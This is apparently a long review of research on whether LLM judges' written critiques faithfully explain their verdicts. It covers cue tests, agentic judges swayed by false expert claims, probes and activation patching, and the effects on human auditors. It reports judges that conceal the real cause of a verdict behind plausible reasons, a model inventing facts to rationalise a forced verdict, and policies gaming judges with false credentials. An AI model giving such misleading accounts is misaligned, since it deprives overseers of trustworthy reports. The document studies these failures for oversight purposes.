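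The researchers searched DeepSeek-R1's thinking text for a list of words and phrases to see whether its reasoning acknowledged the consequences. They found no matches in its 4,560 judgments under the three prompts. They did not run this check on the other two judges.

A result of exactly zero is surprising, because the search terms included "consequence", "permanently" and "production", which could easily appear for unrelated reasons in thousands of discussions of weapons, drugs and dangerous chemicals. The search may not have worked as intended. The verdict shifts do not depend on the search, but the finding that DeepSeek-R1 never acknowledged the stakes does, so someone should check that finding by reading a sample of the reasoning.

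### Judges that can check the evidence

The judges discussed so far could only read the text they were given. An agentic judge can also run code, query a database or open web pages to check whether another AI agent completed a task. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether this ability to check protects judges from a misleading cue.

The researchers used four judges on five datasets of tasks such as reorganizing files, migrating databases and fixing software. Each judge first assessed the agent's work three times without a cue, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this but added a sentence telling the judge that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. They used automated checks and other known answers to determine which verdicts were right.

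The table shows how many initially correct verdicts became wrong.

| Judge | Correct verdicts without the claim | Became wrong with the claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 747 | 287 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 691 | 196 | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 707 | 169 | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 731 | 78 | 11% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the claim, at 76.3%. If someone made the false claim only in cases Opus 4.7 had judged correctly, its accuracy would fall to 47.0%, the lowest of the four judges. Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant to the claim, but it may have been helped by the fact that two of the five datasets consisted of its own earlier work.

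Some verdicts would have changed on a repeat run anyway, and the study does not report how many. But random variation can't explain most of the effect. The confident expert claim overturned 26% of correct verdicts, while a weak remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the work overturned 8%, and random changes should have been about equally common in both tests.

The two Claude judges usually found the right evidence but decided against it. In 75% of Opus's harmful verdict changes and 67% of Sonnet's, the judge had reached the correct conclusion before siding with the expert. Brown and colleagues had three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, compare the runs with and without the expert's claim and classify each failure by majority vote. More investigation did not help the judges, and their verdicts changed somewhat more often in longer runs, perhaps partly because difficult cases take longer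 to check.

Unlike most judges in the label tests, some agentic judges cited the cue. One judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had reached a database, then failed the agent because an expert had reported failure. It wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." The verdict is wrong, but the critique is faithful, so an auditor can see the reason for the verdict and ask whether the expert review ever took place.

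Other explanations did not reveal the expert claim's influence. In a research task about films, an agent's answer named a Wikipedia page in a footnote but didn't link to it. The judge accepted the footnote and passed the agent in all three runs without the expert claim, but failed it in all three runs with the claim. In the explanation quoted in the paper, the judge blamed the missing link and a "questionable" choice of another page, and did not mention the expert.

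A third example falls in between. An agent had to write three text-editor macros (recorded sequences of keystrokes). While investigating, the judge noted that all the stated requirements were met and guessed that the "pre-screener" had objected to two trivial macros. It then lowered its completeness score from 100 to 88, explaining that the macros did not satisfy the "spirit" of the task. In the quoted explanation, the judge presents this objection as its own, so only someone who read the full record would learn that it came from a guess about the pre-screener.

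Brown and colleagues did not count how often the final explanations mentioned the expert, so their study can't show which of these patterns is typical.

### When a label is real evidence

Treating every response to a label as a bias may be unfair. If someone can't tell which of two medical answers is correct but knows that a doctor wrote one, choosing the doctor's answer is sensible. A factual answer from 1950 is also more likely to be out of date than one from 2025. Marioriyad and colleagues' prompt displayed these labels without telling judges to ignore them, so a judge could reasonably assume they were there to help.

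Some of the results fit this view. Five of the six judges shifted more in response to dates when comparing factual answers than when comparing stories, as would be expected if they treated dates as evidence that an answer was current. Llama 3, for example, shifted by 37 points on factual answers and 14 on stories. In a separate test by Brown and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 also gave more weight to claims from a domain expert than to the same kind of claim from another AI judge.

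But this can't justify all the shifts. A story's date reveals little about its quality, yet it changed at least 71 of Claude 3 Haiku's 100 verdicts. An expert's opinion is most useful when the judge can't check the facts, so it should count for much less after the judge has queried the database and found all 200 records.

Ignoring such information completely can leave wrong verdicts uncorrected. The expert claim corrected 30% of the verdicts that Sonnet 4.6 had initially got wrong. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut harmful changes from 18% to 5% on average across the datasets, but it also cut these corrections to 12%. In some corrections, the judge simply agreed with a claim that happened to be true, but across all four judges, about a third came from better checking. In one of these, the claim led Sonnet 4.6 to find an archived copy of a blocked web page, which showed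 that the agent's answer was wrong.

Even when using a label is reasonable, leaving it out of the critique misleads the auditor. If a critique praises an answer's accuracy when the judge relied on an "expert" label, the auditor will think the judge checked the facts and won't know to check whether the label is true. In the experiments, all the source and date labels were invented, so that check would have revealed the problem.

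In reinforcement learning, such labels are much weaker evidence, because a policy can write "as a medical expert" or "updated in 2025" in its own answer whether or not it is true. If the judge rewards such claims, they will become more common and less informative. A label is useful only if it comes from a reliable source, such as a verified publication record.

### Newer judges

The studies by Marioriyad, Gupta, Tapwal and their colleagues mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer judges may behave differently. In the most recent tests, some older weaknesses have faded and others remain.

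Chae, Kim and colleagues tested ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026). Each judge rated sets of 20 story ingredients that it or another model had selected from a shared list of prewritten sentences, so writing style could not reveal which model had selected them.

The researchers then labeled each set as the judge's "own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The same sets averaged about 4.9 out of 7 with the first label and 4.5 with the second. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, so simple labels still influenced the leading models of mid-2026. The true source of the selection had no significant effect. The judges also wrote short justifications, but the experiment measured scores, so it does not show whether the justifications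 mentioned the label.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff compared two judges from 2024 with five newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. To account for random changes in verdicts, they sent each original prompt twice and counted a cue's effect only to the extent that it changed more verdicts than repetition did. Their prompt told judges to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the models that wrote them.

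The 2026 judges hardly changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places. This is an improvement, since sensitivity to order is one of the best-known biases in AI judges. But the instruction to ignore order may have helped, and agentic judges of the same year still changed their verdicts in response to a false expert claim.

Lukassen and colleagues mainly studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each answer and write no critique. These models cost about 37 times less to run than the 2026 judges, which makes them attractive for large-scale use. All eight they tested changed some verdicts when the answers swapped places. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone, such as an angry or cheerful one, reduced a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. These models can't write a misleading critique, but they also give auditors no reasons to read, so auditors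 can discover what affects the verdicts mainly by changing the inputs.

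## Whether the written critique produces the verdict

Cue tests can show that a critique leaves out something that changed the verdict, but they don't show whether writing the critique affects the verdict. The points a judge makes as it writes may help decide the verdict, or the judge may settle on one early, perhaps before the first word of the critique, and then write reasons that fit.

Several experiments can help tell these apart:

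- Remove the critique. If verdicts change, writing it had an effect.
- Replace the critique with one that argues for the other answer. If the verdict follows, the judge relies on what is written.
- Examine the judge's internal state before it starts to write. If that state already predicts the final verdict, the judge may have settled early.

An early signal of the verdict does not prove that the critique has no effect, because in an easy case any careful reasoning would lead to the same verdict. A judge could also lean one way at first and then change its verdict because of what it writes.

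### Reading a preference from a judge's activations

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer passes on numbers called activations, and the last layer determines the next word. A probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to predict something from these activations, without changing the model.

In *Opening LLM Judges* (September 2026), Mukherjee and Sitaram used probes to test whether judges that give wrong verdicts still contain the information needed for right ones. Their main test used the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer in each pair looks better. They ran 50 judges with downloadable weights on every pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

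| Method of choosing | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| The judges' verdicts | 45.6% |
| Always picking the shorter answer | 79.9% |
| Probe on the judges' activations | 84.6% |
| Probe after removing nine surface features | 68.6% |
| The same probe trained on shuffled labels | 50.7% |

The judges did worse than chance, although their median accuracy on the easy part of the benchmark was 89%. A probe trained on human labels did far better using the same judges' activations.

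The probe's 84.6% accuracy overstates what it found about quality, because always picking the shorter answer would score 79.9%. Removing the influence of length, position, formatting and other surface features before training the probe lowered its accuracy to 68.6%, so about half of its advantage over chance had depended on those features. The remaining advantage suggests that the activations contain some information about which answer is better, although it could also reflect unmeasured surface features.

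Maiya, Liu and colleagues, in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, had already found that probes recovered preferences more accurately than judges' written verdicts did, across four model families. Mukherjee and Sitaram then tested when probes help. Across eight benchmarks, the probe gained most where answer length alone could predict the human label. On two benchmarks where length could not predict the label, the probe did slightly worse than averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders of the answers.

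The probe also gave no advantage on two tasks in which judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. Neither the judges' scores nor the probe's predictions had any meaningful correlation with human scores on these tasks, so the tasks are a poor guide to single-answer scoring in general, which is common in reinforcement learning.

### Changing activations to change the verdict

A probe can find information in a judge that has no effect on its verdict. Researchers test for an effect with activation patching, in which they copy activations from one run of a model into another and check whether the output changes.

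Mukherjee and Sitaram ran each judge on a pair of answers, then again with the order reversed. Suppose the judge chose A in the original run. In the reversed run, the same answer appears as B. They copied one layer's activations from the reversed run into the original, at the point just before the verdict, and let the remaining layers finish. If the output changed from A to B, the copied activations carried enough information to determine the verdict.

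They repeated this at ten depths and recorded the earliest layer at which patching changed most of a judge's verdicts. The median was 58% of the way through the network, or around layer 23 of a 40-layer model. This is a rough estimate, because they tested only 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

The verdict usually became readable much later. Applying the model's own output step to earlier layers first revealed the final verdict at a median depth of 91%. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, patching changed the verdict at an earlier layer than the one where it became readable. The middle layers can therefore hold information that determines the verdict in a form that later layers use but the output step does not reveal.

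*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports similar results from a different method. It identifies a small set of connections in the middle and late layers that judges use across several evaluation tasks, followed by separate connections for each output format. Disabling the shared connections destroyed the models' ability to judge. This could explain why a judge gives conflicting verdicts when asked for a rating and for a category, since the evaluation can stay the same while the step that turns it into an output differs.

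### Locating position and length bias

Mukherjee and Sitaram also looked for the parts of the network responsible for two well-known biases. When they switched off a few attention heads, which move information between words, position bias fell by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Switching off heads they had selected on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others.

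The judges' length bias corresponded to a direction in their activations, meaning a pattern of numbers that rises and falls with answer length. Removing this direction lowered the measured bias from 0.41 to -0.11, a slight preference for shorter answers. The judges' verdicts did not move closer to the human labels, so removing a known bias does not guarantee that a judge will rely on something better.

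These interventions could help where cue tests work poorly, because removing the length direction doesn't change the text of the answers. If removing it changed a verdict whose critique mentioned only accuracy, researchers would have evidence that the critique omitted a cause. That evidence would be imperfect, because the direction may also capture features that accompany length, such as detail. Mukherjee and Sitaram did not compare their interventions with critiques.

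Explanations based on a model's internals can also mislead. A common shortcut estimates how much each component contributes to the output without having to switch the component off. These estimates correlated only weakly (0.31) with the effects researchers measured when they did switch components off, mainly because most of the effects on the output passed through other components.

### Using the probe to flag errors and label training data

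A probe returns a confidence level as well as a choice, so a developer can send the least confident cases to a person. Mukherjee and Sitaram measured average accuracy on the remaining cases as they set aside a growing share of uncertain ones. On adversarial LLMBar, this average was 82.2% with the probe's confidence and 43.1% with the judge's own. The judge tended to be more confident when it was wrong, so relying on its confidence would have left many of its wrong verdicts unreviewed. On benchmarks where length did not predict the labels, the probe offered little or no improvement.

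The researchers also used the probe to label training data. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. On a held-out part of LLMBar, the model preferred the right answer 46.3% of the time after training on one judge's verdicts, 78.7% after training on the probe's choices, and 82.5% after training on human labels. On RewardBench 2, another benchmark, the probe's labels added at most about 3 percentage points.

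The probe needs some human labels from the task it is used on. With 256 labels, it averaged 68.2% across six judges and four benchmarks. The judges' ordinary verdicts averaged 56.8%, or 61.7% when the prompt told the judges to ignore length and position. A probe trained on one benchmark often failed on another. In a smaller comparison, retraining part of the judge on the same 256 labels worked better on average than the probe.

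A probe that improves the labels does not give an auditor better explanations. When the developer replaces the judge's verdict with the probe's, any critique the judge has written supports the discarded verdict, and the probe produces no written reasons for the new one.

### Decoding, influence and use

It is tempting to conclude that these judges "knew" the right answer and gave the wrong one. Mukherjee and Sitaram avoid this wording and separate three claims:

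- Decodability: a probe can predict the human label from the judge's activations.
- Causal influence: changing the activations changes the verdict.
- Causal use: the judge relied on the information that the probe found when it reached its verdict.

Probing shows that information can be decoded from the judge's activations, and patching shows that the activations influence the verdict, but neither shows that the judge used that information to reach its verdict. Suppose one answer gives a wrong date. The judge's activations may represent the error, and a probe trained on human labels can learn to detect such errors, but the judge may still have chosen based on length. Patching doesn't rule this out, because it replaces all the activations at one point in a layer, including many that have nothing to do with the date.

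The depth at which patching first changed a judge's verdicts did not predict how much the probe improved on that judge (a correlation of 0.06), so the activations that determine the verdict may be largely separate from the information the probe reads.

### Verdicts given without a critique

The experiments also don't show whether critiques affect the verdict, because Mukherjee and Sitaram do not describe the judges writing any. They took each verdict from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible verdicts immediately after reading the prompt. "58% of depth" therefore means 58% of the way through the network's layers at that moment, not partway through a critique.

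An appendix table lists "CoT pre-commit" (CoT is chain of thought) as about 0.80. This might mean that about 80% of the time, judges had settled on a verdict before writing their reasoning. The paper does not explain how the researchers measured the value, so it is not usable evidence.

The results therefore apply most directly to verdict-first judges. With a critique-first judge, the pathways that carry position and length bias could also operate while the judge writes. A judge that prefers longer answers might look harder for strengths in the longer one, and the resulting critique might then determine the verdict. To test this, researchers could train a probe to predict the judge's final verdict and apply it before the critique, halfway through and at the end. They could also patch activations before the judge starts writing and see whether both the critique and the verdict change.

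### Removing the critique

A more direct test is to stop the judge from writing a critique. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 13 judges. The researchers collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had each judge compare every pair in both orders, either explaining its reasoning before choosing or giving only the verdict. They counted a pair as inconsistent if swapping the order of the answers did not exactly reverse the verdict.

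The easy pairs came from six models of very different ability. The hard pairs came from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the answers were closer in quality. The hard pairs resemble the setting in GRPO, where the judge scores several answers that one policy gives to the same prompt. The table shows the share of inconsistent pairs for five of the judges.

| Judge | Easy, with critique | Easy, without | Hard, with critique | Hard, without |
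|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 15.2% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

Without a critique, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent on easy pairs, but only 7 did on hard pairs. On hard pairs, Qwen3-30B became much less consistent and DeepSeek-V3 became much more consistent. Random variation is unlikely to explain such large changes, because repeating the ordinary test ten times with two Qwen models barely changed the results.

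Writing the critique therefore affects many verdicts, though not always for the better. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* likewise found that removing written reasoning often improved judges' performance, especially when researchers averaged over the possible scores instead of taking the most likely one.

The test measures consistency, but a judge can be consistently wrong. Some of the 13 judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models that may have kept thinking before they answered. The experiment also cannot show which part of a critique mattered, or whether any of its stated reasons did, because writing itself gives a model more computation before it must choose.

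Another of Feng and colleagues' experiments provides some evidence that the content matters. They had a judge write one list of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair of answers, which reduced inconsistency by 16.1%. They suggest that judges otherwise change their standards from one pair to the next. If so, the criteria in a critique may describe that comparison reasonably well but poorly predict how the judge will assess other answers to the same question.

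### Verdicts that settle early but still depend on the reasons

An early verdict can still depend on what the model writes next. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) studied this with LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model. Unlike most language models, which write from left to right, LLaDA starts with a blank output and fills in one piece at a time, in any order, so a researcher can watch the verdict form while the justification is still incomplete.

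The model read claims with supporting evidence, decided whether each claim was true or false, and wrote a short justification. Even when the prompt asked for the justification first, the model settled on a verdict within the first few steps. Its accuracy fell from 86.2% with no delay to 71.9% when it had to complete 90% of the justification before giving the verdict. It often had the right verdict early but changed it as errors accumulated in the justification.

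Devasier then forced the model to start with a wrong verdict and write the justification after it. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the forced verdict and supported the right one. In the other 56%, the model rationalized the wrong verdict, usually through faulty logic and sometimes by inventing facts. For example, the evidence confirmed that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the US Supreme Court but gave no date. When the model was forced to call a true claim about her confirmation false, it wrote that the claim's date was wrong and supplied an incorrect one.

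Finally, Devasier gave the model these justifications, hid words such as "true" and "supported", and had it fill in only the verdict. Accuracy fell to 57.3%. The model had the same evidence as before and still followed bad reasoning. With justifications written by people, accuracy was 97.1%, but this result is less informative because a good justification nearly states the verdict.

LLaDA therefore settled on a verdict early, wrote reasons to fit a verdict it was given, and changed its verdict in response to written reasons. The evidence comes from one model on a fact-checking task, with outputs of only 64 tokens (words or parts of words). Unlike LLaDA, ordinary AI judges write from left to right, so they may behave differently.

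### Reasons that a judge writes down and then overrules

Evidence from left-to-right judges suggests that written reasons influence them only partly. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had judges compare claims with evidence and choose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The benchmark labelled the claim "conflicting", but a panel of three judges returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

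In another experiment, four newer judges first listed the evidence for and against each claim, then received their own lists before choosing a verdict. The lists changed some verdicts. With them, GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side on 18.0% of the claims labeled "conflicting", down from 29.3% without them. The share fell by 8 to 9 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b, and did not clearly change for Mistral Small 4. GPT-5.6 Terra also chose "conflicting" more often when the evidence pointed only one way, so part of its improvement was a general shift toward that verdict.

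Even with their lists available, judges often gave verdicts that did not reflect the evidence they had listed. GPT-5.6 Terra still picked a side on 27 of the "conflicting" claims, and for 18 of those its own list contained evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 picked a side on 33, and its list contained opposing evidence for 23 of them. Some of these verdicts may have been reasonable, because the labels are debatable. When two people independently relabeled 20 claims, they agreed on only 10.

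Such a list would show an auditor that the judge had found the opposing evidence, but not why the judge had discounted it. A critique can accurately report what the judge noticed but reveal little about how it weighed those points.

### Why probabilities at the verdict reveal little

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities might show how close a judge came to a different verdict. If "conflicting" had a 40% chance when the judge wrote "refuted", that would suggest to an auditor that the decision was close.

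Xu used 279 responses, apparently all from gpt-oss-120b, to test whether the written critique produces the verdict. The prompt required written reasoning before the verdict. By the time the model reached the verdict, it gave its chosen word a probability of at least 99.998% in every response. In all 57 cases where it had picked a side on a claim labeled "conflicting", that word was not among the 20 most likely tokens.

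If a judge's verdict has a near-certain probability after written reasoning, that probability shows how well the verdict fits the preceding text, not how close the decision was when the judge began. When the reasoning ends with "the evidence therefore refutes the claim", the judge does little more than copy that conclusion. The probability would be just as high if the judge had chosen its verdict early and written the reasoning to justify it. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* describes a milder version of this effect, in which written reasoning concentrates the probabilities on fewer scores.

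Researchers can better measure how close a decision is by running the judge many times from the beginning. A judge might choose A in six of ten runs and B in four, with almost 100% probability on the chosen letter each time. The 6–4 split shows that the decision was close, which the probabilities do not, but it doesn't show what determined the verdict in any one run.

### What an auditor can infer

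A critique can produce the verdict and still leave out the decisive cause. Imagine a judge chooses Answer B in 50 of 100 pairs when it sees no labels, and in 70 when a label says an expert wrote B. Its critiques discuss accuracy and never mention the label. A researcher then removes the label, gives the judge the critiques it wrote when the label was present, and asks only for a verdict. The judge now chooses B in 65 pairs.

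The label therefore had most of its effect, 15 of the 20 extra choices, by leading the judge to write more favorable comments about B, which then produced the verdicts. Zaman and Srivastava's experiment suggests that hints a model doesn't mention can affect its answers to questions in the same way.

An auditor who tested only whether the critique affects the verdict would find that it does, and might wrongly conclude that the critique fully explains the verdict. An ordinary cue test can reveal the cause the critique omits, and changing the cue while holding the critique fixed shows how much of the cue's effect does not pass through the critique. Both tests need only new prompts, so an auditor can run them on a closed model, whereas probing and patching require access to the model's activations.

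## How unfaithful critiques affect human auditors

An auditor uses a judge's critiques to decide whether a particular verdict is right and whether to trust the judge on verdicts that nobody will check. An unfaithful critique can lead to an error in either decision.

The first error is accepting a wrong verdict because its critique is persuasive. A judge might choose the worse of two medical answers because it is the longer one, then praise it for being thorough. The auditor agrees that thoroughness is a good reason and lets the verdict stand.

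The second error is to trust the judge in general because its critiques look principled. Critiques rarely mention the cues that changed the judge's verdicts, so an auditor could read fifty critiques about accuracy and approve a judge that bases its verdicts mostly on length. This can happen even if all fifty verdicts are right, because the longer answers may also have been the better ones. This error has wider consequences than a single wrong verdict because a developer may then use the judge to score many thousands of training answers.

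### An audit of 1,000 verdicts

Suppose a judge has compared 1,000 pairs of answers and chosen the worse answer in 100 of them. In 60 of these cases, it preferred the longer answer and wrote a plausible critique about accuracy. In the other 40, it reasoned carelessly and the critique shows it, for instance by misquoting an answer. One auditor reads only the critiques, and another reads the answers and checks them. The rates below are assumptions for illustration, not measurements:

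- The critique reader rejects half of the 40 verdicts with careless critiques and none of the 60 with plausible ones.
- The answer checker rejects 70% of the wrong verdicts of each kind.
- Each auditor also rejects 5% of the 900 correct verdicts by mistake.
- Reading a critique takes 1 minute, and checking a pair of answers takes 10.

| | Critique reader | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts rejected | 20 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
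| Wrong verdicts due to length rejected | 0 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Correct verdicts rejected | 45 | 45 |
| Verdicts accepted | 935 | 885 |
| Share of accepted verdicts that are wrong | 8.6% | 3.4% |
| Time | 17 hours | 167 hours |

Before the audit, 10% of the verdicts are wrong. Reading the critiques lowers this to only 8.6%, while checking the answers lowers it to 3.4% but takes ten times as long.

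In the 17 hours the critique reader spends, the answer checker could check 100 randomly chosen verdicts. About 10 would be wrong, and the checker would reject about 7 of those. The critique reader rejects 20, so reading critiques removes more wrong verdicts per hour.

Reading critiques is a poor way to assess the judge, though. All 20 errors that the critique reader finds come from careless reasoning, so the reader never learns about the length bias that causes most of the errors. In about 4 of the 7 errors that the checker finds, the judge would have chosen a longer but worse answer, which might be enough for the checker to think of testing for length bias.

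These results depend heavily on the assumption that plausible critiques always succeed. A limited search found no experiment in which auditors read judge critiques already known to be unfaithful, so the effect on auditors is inferred from studies of people reading other kinds of AI explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists evaluating what explanations omit as a task for future research.

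### Whether readers notice a false explanation

The closest experiment used deliberately false explanations. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were news reporters choosing headlines with an AI assistant's help. Some of the assistant's suggestions came with explanations, and the researchers had told the model to give a false account of its reasoning in some of those explanations.

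People reported about the same trust in suggestions with or without false explanations when they rated them one at a time, but placed those with false explanations lower when they ranked them side by side. An auditor usually sees one critique per verdict, so the ratings are the better guide to an ordinary audit. The rankings suggest that auditors might notice more if they could compare critiques, such as the two that a judge writes before and after a label swap.

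The experiment measured self-reported trust, not whether people made worse decisions. The researchers also didn't check that the "genuine" explanations were faithful. A model told to lie may write less convincing text than a judge that sincerely lists good reasons but leaves out the decisive one.

Readers may also misunderstand which parts of a text influenced what came later. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took two models' reasoning about simple math problems, removed one sentence at a time, and recorded which removals changed a later sentence. They then showed 80 people the later sentence and four earlier ones, only one of which had affected it. People picked the right one 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

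This is weaker evidence about critiques than it may seem. In the paper's example, removing the influential sentence, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," changed how the model continued, but not necessarily its answer. People may be better at identifying which reason supports a conclusion than at predicting the effect of a filler sentence. But an auditor who wants to know what caused a verdict faces a similar problem.

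### Critiques as lists of possible flaws

The case for giving people critiques goes back to the 2022 experiments by Saunders and colleagues. Labelers read a summary of some aspect of a long passage and wrote down every flaw they could find. Some of them also saw eight critiques by a model and could adopt any they agreed with. These labelers found about 50% more flaws and, as a result, gave model-written summaries lower ratings, averaging 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6 from labelers without help.

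People who see many critiques might accept bad ones. To test this, the researchers had some summary writers plant a subtle flaw. Other labelers found the flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. The writers considered 71% of the assisted labelers' critiques valid, compared with 73% for unassisted labelers. The extra critiques that came with assistance were therefore about as good as the rest, even though labelers edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they adopted.

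Faithfulness mattered little in this task because readers could check the critiques against the passage. If a critique is that a summary fails to mention that the story takes place in a video game, it is useful if it is true, whatever led the model to write it. But a judge's critique also serves as an account of why the judge chose one answer over another, and a reader can't check that account against the answers. Auditors can therefore rely on critiques more for finding flaws than for learning what a judge rewards.

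A critique can be incomplete even when read only as a list of flaws. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could point out the flaw to a person. They found no clear trend of this gap shrinking in larger models. So when a critique mentions no flaws, an auditor can't assume that the model detected none.

### One-sided and two-sided explanations

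Auditors often can't check an answer themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied this situation using difficult math, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each saw eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for correctly judging which were right.

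The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw either R1's full reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation arguing for the answer, or one arguing both for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 54.2% | 6.7 | 47.3% |
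| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.0% | 17.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 51.0% | 13.6 | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 76.0% | 54.0% | 22.0 | 41.9% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Elsewhere, the paper gives slightly different figures, including 60.4% and 74.0% for the first two acceptance rates of right answers.

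One-sided arguments made people accept more answers, both correct and incorrect, while showing arguments for and against together produced the lowest false trust. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided explanations significantly increase false trust compared with showing no explanation, but in their own table false trust was highest when people saw only the answer. They attribute this result to the participants' limited knowledge. But they assigned participants to groups at random, so limited knowledge should have affected every group about equally.

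They also describe these explanations as persuasive but not informative. A better test of that claim is how much more often people accepted right answers than wrong ones. The difference was 6.7 points without an explanation and 17.0 points with a one-sided one. One-sided explanations seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, even though they also led people to accept slightly more wrong answers.

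The rise in accepted wrong answers, from 54.2% to 58.0%, is the clearest support for the researchers' concern. But each figure comes from about 100 judgments, so the 4-point rise could easily be due to chance, as could the 7-point drop with two-sided explanations. The study is good evidence that one-sided explanations don't protect people from wrong answers, but weak evidence that they lead people to accept more of them.

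The helpfulness ratings are more relevant to unfaithful critiques. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the one-sided explanations after R1 had answered, so they were not R1's account of its own reasoning. Participants still rated 83.0% of them as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's actual reasoning, possibly because the explanations were easier to read.

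### Why explanations helped on law school questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a much larger benefit from explanations. Eighty university students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose six questions that the model answered correctly and four that it answered incorrectly. They measured recovery, which is how often people rejected a wrong AI answer and chose the right one.

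| Shown to participants | Agreed with right AI answers | Recovered from wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With AI probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model answered 60% of the questions correctly. People with AI explanations were more accurate, but they still failed to correct more than half of the model's errors.

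In the exam study, the prompt asked ChatGPT-5 to write one or two sentences about every answer choice and how it related to the argument, so a reader could find points in favor of an answer the model had rejected. In this respect, the explanations resembled Palod and colleagues' two-sided arguments more than their one-sided ones.

A second experiment by Cohen and colleagues fits this interpretation. The researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain only its top choice for each visual puzzle. People who saw these explanations recovered from 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of any form of AI help in that experiment, though the differences were not statistically significant.

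Covering every choice can't be the whole reason, because the experts' explanations also covered every choice and helped much less. The tasks also differed in what readers could check. An LSAT question contains the argument that the explanation discusses, so a careful reader can compare the two, whereas the exam problems required scientific knowledge that most participants lacked. The LSAT participants were also more educated and had to choose among several answers, while those in the exam study only had to judge whether an answer was right. No experiment has varied these factors separately.

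In *LLM4Trust* (2026), explanations from an AI evaluator that assesses trustworthiness also helped, making 20 volunteers 28.97% more accurate and 24.73% more confident. However, the study did not test the effect of unfaithful explanations.

Confidence can also rise when accuracy does not. In another puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues had 27 people answer first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. After people saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, and their average confidence went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a scale from 1 to 5. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose to 3.81, but their accuracy was 48.8%. An auditor in the same position would have less reason to check further.

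### Showing the evidence without the reasoning

If the evidence helps people and the argument misleads them, developers could show only the evidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on fact-checking. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker could search the web, quote sources, reason about each claim and rate the sentence.

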